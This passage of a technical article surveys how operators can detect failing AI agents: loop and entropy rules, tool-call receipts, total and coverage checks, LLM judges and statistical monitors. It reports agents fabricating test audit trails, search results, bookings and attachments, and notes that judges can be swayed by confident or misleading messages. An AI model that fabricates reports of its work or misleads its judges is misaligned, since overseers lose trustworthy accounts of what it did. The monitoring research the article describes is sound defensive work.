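| All to the same tool | 0 | 0 |
| Four to one tool, one to another | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Three to one tool, two to another | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Two, two and one | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Two to one tool, three to three others | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| All to different tools | 1.61 | 2.32 |

Low entropy suggests a loop and high entropy suggests disorder, so a detector with a single threshold misses one of them. SNAGLINE has an optional check that raises an alarm if the entropy of the last 20 tool calls falls below 0.4 bits or rises above 3.4 bits. Entropy falls below 0.4 bits only if at least 19 of the 20 calls go to the same tool. An agent with ten or fewer tools cannot exceed the upper threshold, because even using ten tools equally gives only 3.32 bits.

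The lower threshold also depends on which tools an agent has. An agent that does everything through a command line has an entropy of zero, however varied its commands are, because it uses only one tool. It may still work well. The largest model that Fan and colleagues tested fixed 69.4% of a set of software bugs with little besides a command line, and 65.8% when it also had separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

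SNAGLINE made no errors in its own accuracy test, but a script generated all 76 runs, 40 with a planted failure and 36 without. The test shows that the detectors recognize the patterns their developers had in mind, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform on real agents.

### What "meltdown onset" measures

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, used entropy to look for "meltdown", when an agent goes from coherent work to looping, contradicting what it saw earlier or making up tool output. They define its onset as the first step at which the entropy of a five-call window exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, with 23,392 runs in total.

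The definition can require a minimum increase, to separate a meltdown from ordinary exploration. But when the researchers calibrated the rule on 1,590 runs of short tasks, this minimum came out as zero, so any increase counts. As the table above shows, five calls exceed 1.711 bits whenever they go to at least four different tools. An agent would therefore count as melting down if it read five files in a row, then listed a folder, read a file, wrote a fix, ran the tests and read the log, which is a sensible way to fix a bug.

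The models that did best on long tasks set off the alarm most often. These are the results for six of the ten models on the longest tasks, which would take a person at least two hours:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with a "meltdown" |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.8% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 66.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.5% | 0% |
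| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 0% |

Khanal and colleagues explain this by arguing that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. One of their examples is an agent that keeps calling the same tool with slightly different arguments. But the entropy is calculated only from tool names, so this behavior would lower it. Their harness also ended any run that made the same call three times within six steps, which would have cut some loops short.

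These rates can't show whether the alarm detects collapse or exploration. DeepSeek V3 failed about 20% of the longest tasks and set off the alarm in 19% of runs. The flagged runs could therefore include nearly all of its failures or none of them. A better test would compare flagged and unflagged runs of the same model on the same tasks.

The comparison between models suggests that the measure is more likely to track exploration than collapse. Llama 3.1 8B failed more than nine in ten of the longest tasks without setting off the alarm. Kimi K2.5 completed as many tasks as DeepSeek V3 with about a fifth as many alarms. If the measure tracked collapse, Llama, the weakest model, should have had far more alarms than the other two.

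An agent's output can become more varied while its work gets worse. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of different tool messages rose by 141.7% and its average score fell by 39.1%. The extra variety came from more random sampling, which can also introduce mistakes.

### Repetition in healthy work

The rules for actions disagree on common cases. In this table, "false alarm" means that the rule flags an agent that is working normally.

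| What the agent does | Five identical calls in a row | Same call three times in 12 steps | Same call and same result | Entropy below 0.4 bits over 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries one failing call | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Alternates between reading a file and the same failing edit | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Checks a job whose progress figure keeps rising | False alarm | False alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
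| Reads a long file page by page | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Rewords a fruitless search each time | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

All four rules give the same result for the last two rows, although the agent in the last row is stuck and the one above it is working. Both agents use one tool and give it new arguments each time.

Repeatedly checking a job's status, known as polling, can cause false alarms under the fingerprint rule too. If the job reports only "running" until it finishes, every check before then returns the same result. One solution is a tool that waits and returns only when the status changes. Another is to exempt the polling tool from the repetition rules and limit the total waiting time instead, so that a job that never finishes still raises an alarm.

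Disordered text can also trigger a false alarm. A reasoning model trained only to get the final answer right has no incentive to keep its intermediate work readable. Strange abbreviations, missing words or a switch of language might still help it reach that answer. An odd compression ratio in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence by itself, but stronger evidence if the agent's tool calls and final output also stop making sense.

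### The same failure in new words

Exact-match rules fail as soon as a stuck agent varies what it does. DeepSeek-V3 kept crossing blue and white organisms in the breeding test, but it used new pairs and got new offspring, so a fingerprint rule could have treated every cross as new. Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily emails to its supplier also differed, because each set a shorter deadline.

SNAGLINE has an option to remove changing identifiers before it compares actions. A similar rule that removed numbers would make Haiku's emails look more alike, but it would also make page-by-page reading look like one repeated call, because only the page number changes.

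SNAGLINE also has an optional stagnation check, which raises an alarm when fewer than 5% of the actions in a 50-step window (at most two) are new, for two windows in a row. This would catch an agent that cycles through 15 different searches, which a 12-step window would miss. It would still miss an agent that invents a new search every time.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) instead defines a loop by meaning, as a group of consecutive steps that repeats the same action or intent without advancing the task. A judge, which can be a language model, compares two stretches of a run step by step, using each step's purpose, action, summarized reasoning and tool output. It then decides whether the later stretch repeats the earlier one without visible progress. This definition counts the reworded search as a loop but not the page-by-page reading, as long as the judge can recognize progress.

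Such a judge needs far more computation than a simple rule. SNAGLINE's standard checks take about 2.4 millionths of a second per step. When Shrivastava added a language model that scored every draft, the loop used 129% more tokens than six full rounds without it, even though it stopped earlier. A harness could therefore run the simple rules at every step and call the judge only when their results are unclear. Low entropy without any repeated fingerprints would be a good trigger, because careful reading and fruitless searching both produce that pattern.

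## Checking fluent output against what the agent was given and did

An agent can vary its wording, use its tools in a sensible order and still deliver nothing of value. Rules that only compare its steps with one another won't flag such a run. To catch it, an operator has to compare the agent's text with what the task required, what the tools returned, or what changed in the outside world.

The 108 silent errors in the bug study by Chen and colleagues give an idea of how many errors each comparison could catch. In 18 of them, the model made something up, as the Codex agent did when it wrote an audit trail for browser tests it had never run. In a similar report, a CrewAI agent presented what looked like web search results without calling its search tool. Checking the output against a record of tool calls would expose both fabrications.

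But half of the silent errors, 54, began with the model ignoring an instruction. Such an agent can report truthfully on everything it did and still have done the wrong work, so a check also needs to compare the work with what the task required. The other 36 had various triggers. In one, the harness shortened Codex's context and left out the edits the agent had already made, so the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user.

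Chen and colleagues call for checks that compare an agent's claims with the record of its run. Harness developers have done little about fabricated claims so far. Of the 20 reports of fabrication, only one led to a merged fix in the harness, and in five the developers said the problem lay with the model.

### Records that the agent does not write

An agent that invents a test can also write "test passed" in its own log, so the record of what it did has to come from somewhere else. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) imagines a firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one message, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the message went out. But the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one for that message. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false.

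Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone reads a log: the exact policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would decide the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records may then support the claim that the agent followed the policy, contradict it or leave it undecided. Digital signatures can show that nobody has changed an entry, but not that every action was logged. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record from a system that every action must pass through, such as a mail gateway's log.

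For tool calls, the harness can write the record because it runs the tools. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that creates a receipt for every call. The receipt holds the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few facts from the output (such as senders or prices), and hashes of the input and output. The harness signs it with a key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen. Checking a response against its receipts takes less than 15 milliseconds.

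### Five checks in order of cost

With a record like this, an operator can run five checks, starting with a few lines of code.

| Check | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The final step with an empty message or a bare tool call | An agent that writes "Done" without finishing |
| Coverage | The calls in the record with the calls the task requires | An agent that makes every call and ignores the results |
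| Numeric grounding | The figures in the answer with the figures the tools returned | A wrong figure that came from a tool |
| Result shape | Each tool result with the formats that tool can return | A wrong result in the right format |
| Outside state | The agent's claims with the files, messages or accounts themselves | Anything the checker has no access to |

Dubey (2026) tested checks of the first four kinds in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The completion check takes five lines of code. Of 30 runs at a high temperature with no planted faults, 11 failed, and in seven of those the agent stopped without an answer. The check caught all seven and raised no false alarms.

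Checking whether the last message was empty or a tool call would have missed one of the Codex reports. In that case, the agent wrote that it was continuing and would return results only once it had finished, but its turn had already ended and no more work followed.

The coverage check needs a list of the calls a task requires. An operator can write this list for a routine job, such as looking up three accounts before reporting a balance, but writing one for an open-ended job like market research is much harder.

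### Recomputing a total

Suppose an agent has to look up three expenses and report their total. The tools return 130, 95 and 147, and the agent writes that total spending was 412. A program can check this in four steps:

1. Read the three results from the harness's record.
2. Add them, which gives 372.
3. Compare 372 with the stated total of 412.
4. Report that the total check failed, by 40.

The program doesn't need an answer key because it uses only what the agent received. It can't determine why the total is wrong. The agent may have added incorrectly or included a fourth expense of 40 that no tool returned.

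If the agent had skipped the third lookup and reported 225, its total would have matched the results it received, and only the coverage check would have failed. If the third tool had returned 174 by mistake and the agent had reported 399, the first four checks would all have passed. Dubey concludes that only an outside reference can reveal such a wrong but plausible value.

A more general version of the check requires every amount of money in the answer to match a tool result or an arithmetic combination of results. This rule gets weaker as a run collects more numbers, because a made-up figure is more likely to match a combination by accident. Three results have seven possible sums (counting each result alone), while ten have up to 1,023. In Dubey's tests, the check flagged none of 25 healthy runs and caught 6 of the 11 cases in which prompts provoked an agent into making up its inputs.

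None of this helps with prose that contains no figures, such as "spending rose because of one-off travel costs". The check would also pass "the total of 372 is comfortably within budget" even if no tool had returned a budget.

### The shape of a tool result

A price lookup should return a number, and a document search should return a list of documents. As soon as a result arrives, a program can check it against the formats its tool can return. Dubey's version of this check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of runs with planted corruption in the context and 44% of planted loops, but none of the other planted faults. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the fault's onset.

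This check might have stopped the false "platform crisis" in Wu's assistant system. A rule describing what a point from the user's notes should look like could have rejected the error messages before a model read them.

### Checking the outside world

An agent's report can match the record of its tool calls even when the requested action never happened, because a tool can accept a request without carrying it out. The agent may also fail to check the result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights through a web browser. It clicked a button, didn't take the snapshot that would have shown the resulting page, and wrote "Perfect!" It then added both flights to the user's calendar as confirmed and reported that the booking was complete. A check of the calendar would have found both entries, but only the airline's record could have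 confirmed the booking.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a system that searches both the record of an agent's run and the state the run left behind. In one example, an agent saved a report that put a user's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved gave $1,832.48. The agent told the user only that it had updated the report.

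Sauron works in three stages. First, a model searches for evidence and submits each claim with the exact location of its source. Next, a program checks exact values against that source, and a separate model call assesses claims that need interpretation. That call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. Finally, Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

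The researchers tested it on 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one that contained a planted fault:

| Method | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Model that reads the final response and the full record | 84% | 13% |
| Model that reads only the final response | 51% | 68% |

The model that saw only the final response did worse than chance, flagging clean runs more often than faulty ones. The full record helped a great deal, but not with every fault. When the fault was a silent write failure, in which an action appears to succeed but changes nothing, the model with the full record again flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, while Sauron made no errors. A record of calls can't show that a file never changed, so the checker has to open the file.

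Sauron costs about 21 cents and takes 30 seconds per run, which is too much for every step but reasonable at the end of an important task. All the runs came from one agent that did personal-assistant work in a simulated environment. In real systems, a checker may not be able to inspect everything the agent can change.

### The checks compared with a statistical monitor

Dubey's August 2026 study covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three frameworks and four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5. On a smaller set of runs, Dubey compared the checks with a statistical monitor, which learns what healthy runs look like and flags any run that departs from that.

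| | Total check | Total and coverage checks | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 54% |
| Healthy runs flagged, temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 40% |
| Healthy runs flagged, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 (16%) |

At the lower temperature, the total check and the monitor caught a similar share of failures, but the monitor also flagged about one healthy run in six. The coverage check improved detection the most. Many of these agents must have skipped a required call and then correctly added up what they had.

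Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the first set of runs, which could have made the checks look better than they are. So Dubey collected 120 more runs on new tasks and applied the checks unchanged. The total check caught 54% of failures, and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Llama 3.1 8B then failed 110 of the same 120 tasks. The checks caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the ten successes, though ten runs are too few to judge the false alarm rate with much confidence.

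These results are convincing for tasks in which an agent makes a known set of calls and reports a total, but they don't show that the checks would work as well on other tasks. The monitor doesn't require a list of expected calls or a total to recompute, so an operator can use it where the checks can't be applied.

### Requiring evidence before an agent may stop

A harness can also run these checks when an agent declares that it has finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a gate that does this. For each required part of the answer, the agent must submit a value, the tool results that support it and the operation that produced it. A program then checks that every part is present, that the cited results exist and cover the right subject and dates, and that repeating the operation gives the same value. If any check fails, the agent has to keep working.

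Liu started agents from unfinished work 66 times under each of several stopping rules. Agents stopped early without support for their answers in 40 runs with an existing controller, in 18 when a model read the full record and decided, and in none with the gate. The model also refused to let agents stop in 21 of 66 runs that were already complete, while the gate refused in none.

The gate used about 4,700 more tokens per run than the controller. Someone also has to define the required parts of the answer in advance, and the gate won't detect whether that list is incomplete. The tasks were synthetic lookups and calculations, which suit this method well.

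A gate that sends an agent back to work can contribute to a loop if the agent cannot find the missing evidence. Liu capped each run at four decisions and three more tool calls.

### Claims in ordinary prose

Most agents write more prose than figures, so Basu's system asks the model to label every factual claim by its basis: a tool's output, an inference, an outside source, the absence of results, or no evidence. A program then checks each claim in a way that suits its label. For example, if the agent claims it found no emails, the receipt for the search must show zero results.

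Basu tested this on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. He compared it with asking the model the same question twice and flagging any claim that differed between the two answers.

| Planted error | Caught with receipts | Caught by asking twice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 38% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 35% |
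| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 41% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 52% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 55% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% |

Using receipts raised false alarms on 4% of clean responses, compared with 12% for asking twice. Basu reports that receipts caught 91% of errors overall, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. The planted errors were simple substitutions, such as "5 emails" for "3 emails", so real ones may be harder to catch.

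The method depends partly on the model labeling its statements correctly. Models followed the labeling instructions in about 85% to 92% of responses, and a model could label something it made up as tool output. The program can still catch a wrong count or a call without a receipt, but it may miss a misleading paraphrase.

A claim with no tool evidence can still be true. In Basu's test, 71% of such claims were correct, because the model knew the answer from its training. An agent that drafts a plan or explains a concept will write many sentences that no tool output supports.

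An agent can also make well-supported claims while doing useless work. DeepSeek-V3's notes in the breeding test accurately recorded how many fertilizations had failed, so a grounding check would have passed those lines even though the agent was stuck.

### Semantic entropy

Some methods need no record and look for signs that the model is guessing. The best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model repeatedly asked the same question about the target of a cancer drug sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

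The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling. The researchers used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c, either from the model's token probabilities or simply from the share of answers in the group.
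4. Calculate the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0, even if their wording differs. If they split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03. If all ten mean different things, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. For longer texts, they split a passage into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and tested those.

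The method measures disagreement between samples, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. The researchers state this limit. If an agent's notes contain a wrong total of 412, most samples will probably repeat it, and the entropy will be close to zero. A model in a verbatim loop is nearly certain of each next token, so its samples will also agree, and the low entropy will make it look confident even though it is stuck.

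In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse semantic entropy is at detecting errors that a model repeats. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing.

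In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many in which the model repeated the same wrong answer. If newer models follow the same pattern, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of their errors.

Later methods read the model's internal states as well as its answers. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, train a detector to find the few tokens in an answer whose internal states best signal an error, and combine this with agreement between samples. Their detector did better than semantic entropy alone on four sets of questions. But the harness's records are more useful to an operator who rents a model through a company's interface, because they usually can't read its internal states.

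### Models as judges

Language models can assess prose that fixed rules can't, so many operators have one model judge another's work. Dubey tested this by giving 161 prompts drawn from labeled runs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. Dubey had assumed rates of 90% and 2% when working out how often a harness should call a judge.

The judge and the statistical monitor missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift, in which an agent strays from its task, but only 18% of cases with a corrupted context. The monitor flagged every corrupted run in the same dataset but was less reliable on goal drift, catching between 66% and 86% of cases in four of the five datasets that contained it. An operator who runs both will therefore catch more failures than with either alone.

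The monitor's perfect score on corruption doesn't extend to other datasets. For example, it detected at most 20% of cases in which a search returned the wrong document. The result-shape check wouldn't help there either, since a wrong document can have the right format.

The evidence a judge can read may matter more than the model it runs on. Sanayei and colleagues tested judges on 2,586 criteria that people had already marked as met or unmet. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria it finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are correct. A judge that read only the agent's final response scored no higher than 0.70 with any of eight models. Sauron, which had access to the record and the final state, reached 0.96 with the strongest model.

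A judge can easily catch a false claim when it has the evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent wrote to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached. The judge could see the tool call, which contained no attachment, and marked the task as failed.

A judge with access to the evidence can still be swayed by suggestion. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One of them had also read a false expert opinion that the run was faulty. That judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. A harness should therefore keep earlier verdicts, and probably the agent's own account of its success, out of the judge's prompt.

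*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which confident closing messages misled judges. It also cites a comparison in which judges overestimated how often web agents succeeded and rule-based evaluators underestimated it. The paper itself warns that a judge's error rate changes when developers release a new version of the agent, because the judge then has to assess different output. An operator who updates an agent should therefore also retest the judge.

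### Judges from the same family

A judge built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. Anthropic suspected this of the two agents that ran its office shop. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether a second model could correct a judge that had been influenced by misleading cues. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right answer 66.5% of the time, and a second check by a model from the same family raised this to 74%. GPT-4o, which is from a different family, did better than the same-family check on three of the four kinds of bias tested.

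Tan and colleagues found that models from different families seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. But the Llama model is five times as large, so some of the difference probably comes from its greater knowledge.

Another of their tests separates family from size. They combined a detector that reads the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B with one that reads the states of a second model given the same answers:

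| Second model | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| Small, same family (Qwen2.5-3B) | 0.836 |
| Small, different family (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.845 |
| Large, same family (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.869 |
| Large, different family (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.879 |

Using a different model family added about 0.01, and using a larger model added about 0.03. These figures may not apply directly to an ordinary judge, which reads text rather than the internal states these detectors read. They still suggest choosing a judge mainly for its strength, and preferring one from a different family when two candidates are about equally good.

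AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, recommends checking output before it enters an agent's memory, where later steps and other agents would treat it as fact. It advises using a second model call that receives both the original context and the output, and it warns against asking the model that wrote the text how certain it is. Liu's results support that warning. When an agent checked its own work before stopping, it approved as many unsupported answers (252 of 288) as a rule that accepted its announcement that it was finished.

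### What a person can add

Human readers catch failures that automatic checks miss, as they did with most of the incidents in Wu's assistant system. But a person who reads only the final message has no more evidence than an automated judge that does the same.

Giving that person the full record is rarely practical, because the typical run in the personal-assistant test contained 53 recorded events, and few people would read them all. Sauron attaches the relevant values and their sources to each verdict, so a person can check a doubtful verdict in a minute or two.

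People are most useful for deciding what counts as good work. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron's verdict differed from the human label. In 48 of them, Sauron applied a requirement more strictly than people did, for instance by failing a task over one minor clause. In 62 of the 65, the disagreement was over what the requirement meant rather than over the evidence.

Asking someone to click "approve" is a poor substitute for having them read the output. As Zhao points out, a record can prove that someone approved an email, but not that they understood it. An operator will learn more by having someone read a small random sample of runs that passed every check, with the tool results beside the text, and judge whether anyone could use the output.

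## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the detector

Some checks on an agent give a yes or no, such as whether a stated total matches the tool results. Others give a score, and someone has to set the threshold that triggers an alarm. A cumulative sum is a standard way to add up weak evidence over many steps.

### Adding up weak evidence

A cumulative sum keeps a single running number, S, and updates it after every step:

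S = max(0, previous S + surprise − allowance)

The surprise is a score for how unusual the step was. The allowance is the most surprise a step can have without raising the sum, S. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold.

Suppose healthy steps have a surprise of about 0.2, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 3. During healthy work, each step would lower S by 0.3, but S can't go below zero, so it stays there. If the agent gets stuck and the surprise rises to 0.8, each step adds 0.3:

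| Steps since the agent got stuck | S |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 (alarm) |

A rule applied to each step alone, with a limit of 1, would have missed this agent but raised an alarm for a healthy agent that had one strange step with a surprise of 2. That step adds only 1.5 to the cumulative sum S, and five ordinary steps bring S back to zero. The cumulative sum misses an agent that alternates between surprises of 0.8 and 0.2, because S goes up and down by 0.3 and never reaches the threshold.

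The allowance of 0.5 is halfway between the healthy and stuck averages, which *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) describes as the textbook choice. Raising the threshold delays the alarm proportionally but increases the average time between false alarms exponentially. Doubling the threshold from 3 to 6 would move the alarm from step 10 to step 20. If the lower threshold gave one false alarm per 100 healthy steps, the higher one would give roughly one per 10,000. These relationships hold for high thresholds and independent steps, so they are only a guide for agents, whose steps depend on one another.

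Itkin used cumulative sums on a test set of 2,700 responses to find the token at which a model starts to make things up. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, every detector caught fewer than a third of the cases. The best ones took 11 to 13 tokens to react in the cases they caught. Most of their advantage over a simple detector came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from adding the scores up.

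Even that false-alarm rate is far too high for most uses. A typical response in the test had about 120 tokens, so if errors were independent across tokens, about 70% of healthy responses would raise at least one false alarm.

### A monitor trained on healthy runs

The statistical monitor that Dubey compared with deterministic checks in August 2026 is built on cumulative sums. It works as follows:

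1. After each step, the program records three groups of measurements: what the text is about, how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and facts about the action, such as the tool used and whether it returned an error.
2. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's measurements.
3. The surprise is the prediction error compared with the usual error on healthy runs.
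4. Each group has its own cumulative sum, and the alarm depends on the largest of the three.

Keeping the sums separate prevents a change in a small group, such as token uncertainty, from being lost in an average. This arrangement mattered more than the choice of network. Training takes 1.7 seconds, and scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds.

Detection varied widely across nine sets of runs with planted faults:

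| Planted fault | Share of runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| A chain of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Badly formed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

The monitor is best at detecting faults that change what the agent does. It has little to detect when an agent works normally on bad data. It also misses slow changes of goal, because each step is close to what you would expect from the one before.

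The monitor's advantage also grew when a run continued for longer after a fault. Dubey compared it with a simpler method that judges each step separately. The monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when a run continued for at most three steps after the fault began, and 40 points higher when it continued for nine or more.

In a collection of runs from another project, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs. Most of the failed runs ended within three steps of the fault, and only 6.9% lasted nine steps or more. The monitor detected 51% of these longer runs. The method should work better on zombie agents than on most failures, because zombie agents by definition keep running.

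### Moving a monitor to another model

A monitor trained on one agent's healthy runs may treat another agent's normal behaviour as a fault. Dubey trained a monitor on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and planted faults. Its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random failed run above a random healthy one) was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

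The healthy runs need to have the same model, temperature, tools and kind of work as the deployed agent. The old thresholds can't be trusted for a new model, so an operator who switches models has to collect new healthy runs.

Recalibration may not be enough if the work is very different. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues tested the released version of the monitor on 67,074 runs by a coding agent (*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, 2026). Its AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.55 over the first thirty steps and reached only 0.58 to 0.60 later. Many of these runs failed because the agent's fix was wrong, which is harder to detect than a loop.

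### Hard tasks and failing runs

A good AUROC can also come from recognizing hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two bug fixes that an agent attempted ten times each. It succeeded nine times on the first and once on the second. Now suppose a program gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9, without looking at any of them. There are 100 ways to pair a failed attempt with a successful one:

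- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the program ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, so they tie and count as half.
- In one pair, the program ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90, even though the program can't predict which attempts at either task will fail. It could help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but not which attempts at a given task to stop.

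To remove this effect, the researchers compared only attempts by the same model at the same task. With this restriction, the predictors they tested scored about 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. In one collection of runs by Llama 3 models, the score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures by weaker models were easier to predict. Among 17 models, the score was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.490 and 0.444 for the two strongest.

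In replays of recorded runs under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early led to more solved tasks only when the predictor's AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million.

This is strong evidence against stopping an agent after a few turns because a program predicts it will fail. It applies less to zombie agents, since an operator who finds an agent making the same failed edit for the fiftieth time doesn't need to predict whether it will fail.

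### Classifying, detecting and warning

A monitor can do three different jobs. It can classify a finished response as good or bad, detect a failure that has already begun, or warn before one begins. A high score on one job doesn't mean that the monitor can do the others. PREWARN, a test protocol published in November 2026 by De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, measures all three in three steps:

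1. Calibrate the threshold on one set of responses, so that the monitor stays within a chosen error rate. For repetition, the researchers allowed alarms on 5% of healthy responses in their main results.
2. Run the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold, and record every alarm.
3. Compare the alarms with the onset, the token at which the failure begins.

They tried this on repetition loops in three open models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts. A response counted as a failure only if it was still repeating itself at that limit. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels in the test sets.

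The researchers compared several monitors, including a rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the length limit. Another monitor counts how often the latest run of tokens has already occurred. A third is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while generating each token.

| Model | Monitor | AUROC | First alarm came before the loop | Median first alarm |
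|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
| Apertus | Repeat count | 0.997 | 14% | 187 tokens after |
| Apertus | Probe | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | Length | 0.999 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama | Repeat count | 0.899 | 30% | 156 tokens after |
| Llama | Probe | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | Length | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
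| Mistral | Repeat count | 0.954 | 7% | 156 tokens after |
| Mistral | Probe | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The length rule classifies almost perfectly because every looping response reached the token limit and few healthy ones did. But it flags a response only after the model has used all its tokens, so it gives no early warning. AUROC doesn't measure this delay, so by that metric alone the rule looks as good as the probes.

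The probes gave useful warnings on Apertus and Llama. A version that needs more compute, because it adapts part of the model and runs it a second time, gave warnings up to 232 tokens ahead. On Mistral, both versions detected nearly all the loops, but usually only after they had begun. The Mistral probe's alarm came before the loop in 26% of the responses it flagged, which is only slightly better than the 17% expected from random alarms. Across the models, that chance level ranged from 17% to 34%.

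The warnings were also less reliable on kinds of prompts the probes had not been trained on. On programming contests and medical questions, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, although the thresholds still kept false alarms below 1%.

On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where healthy responses ended, so the probes may have partly learned to detect long responses.

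An earlier detector from Duan and colleagues, who built the LoopBench test, kept a cumulative sum of a probe's scores. De Negri and colleagues report that it warned before 64% to 76% of loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens ahead, but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of healthy responses.

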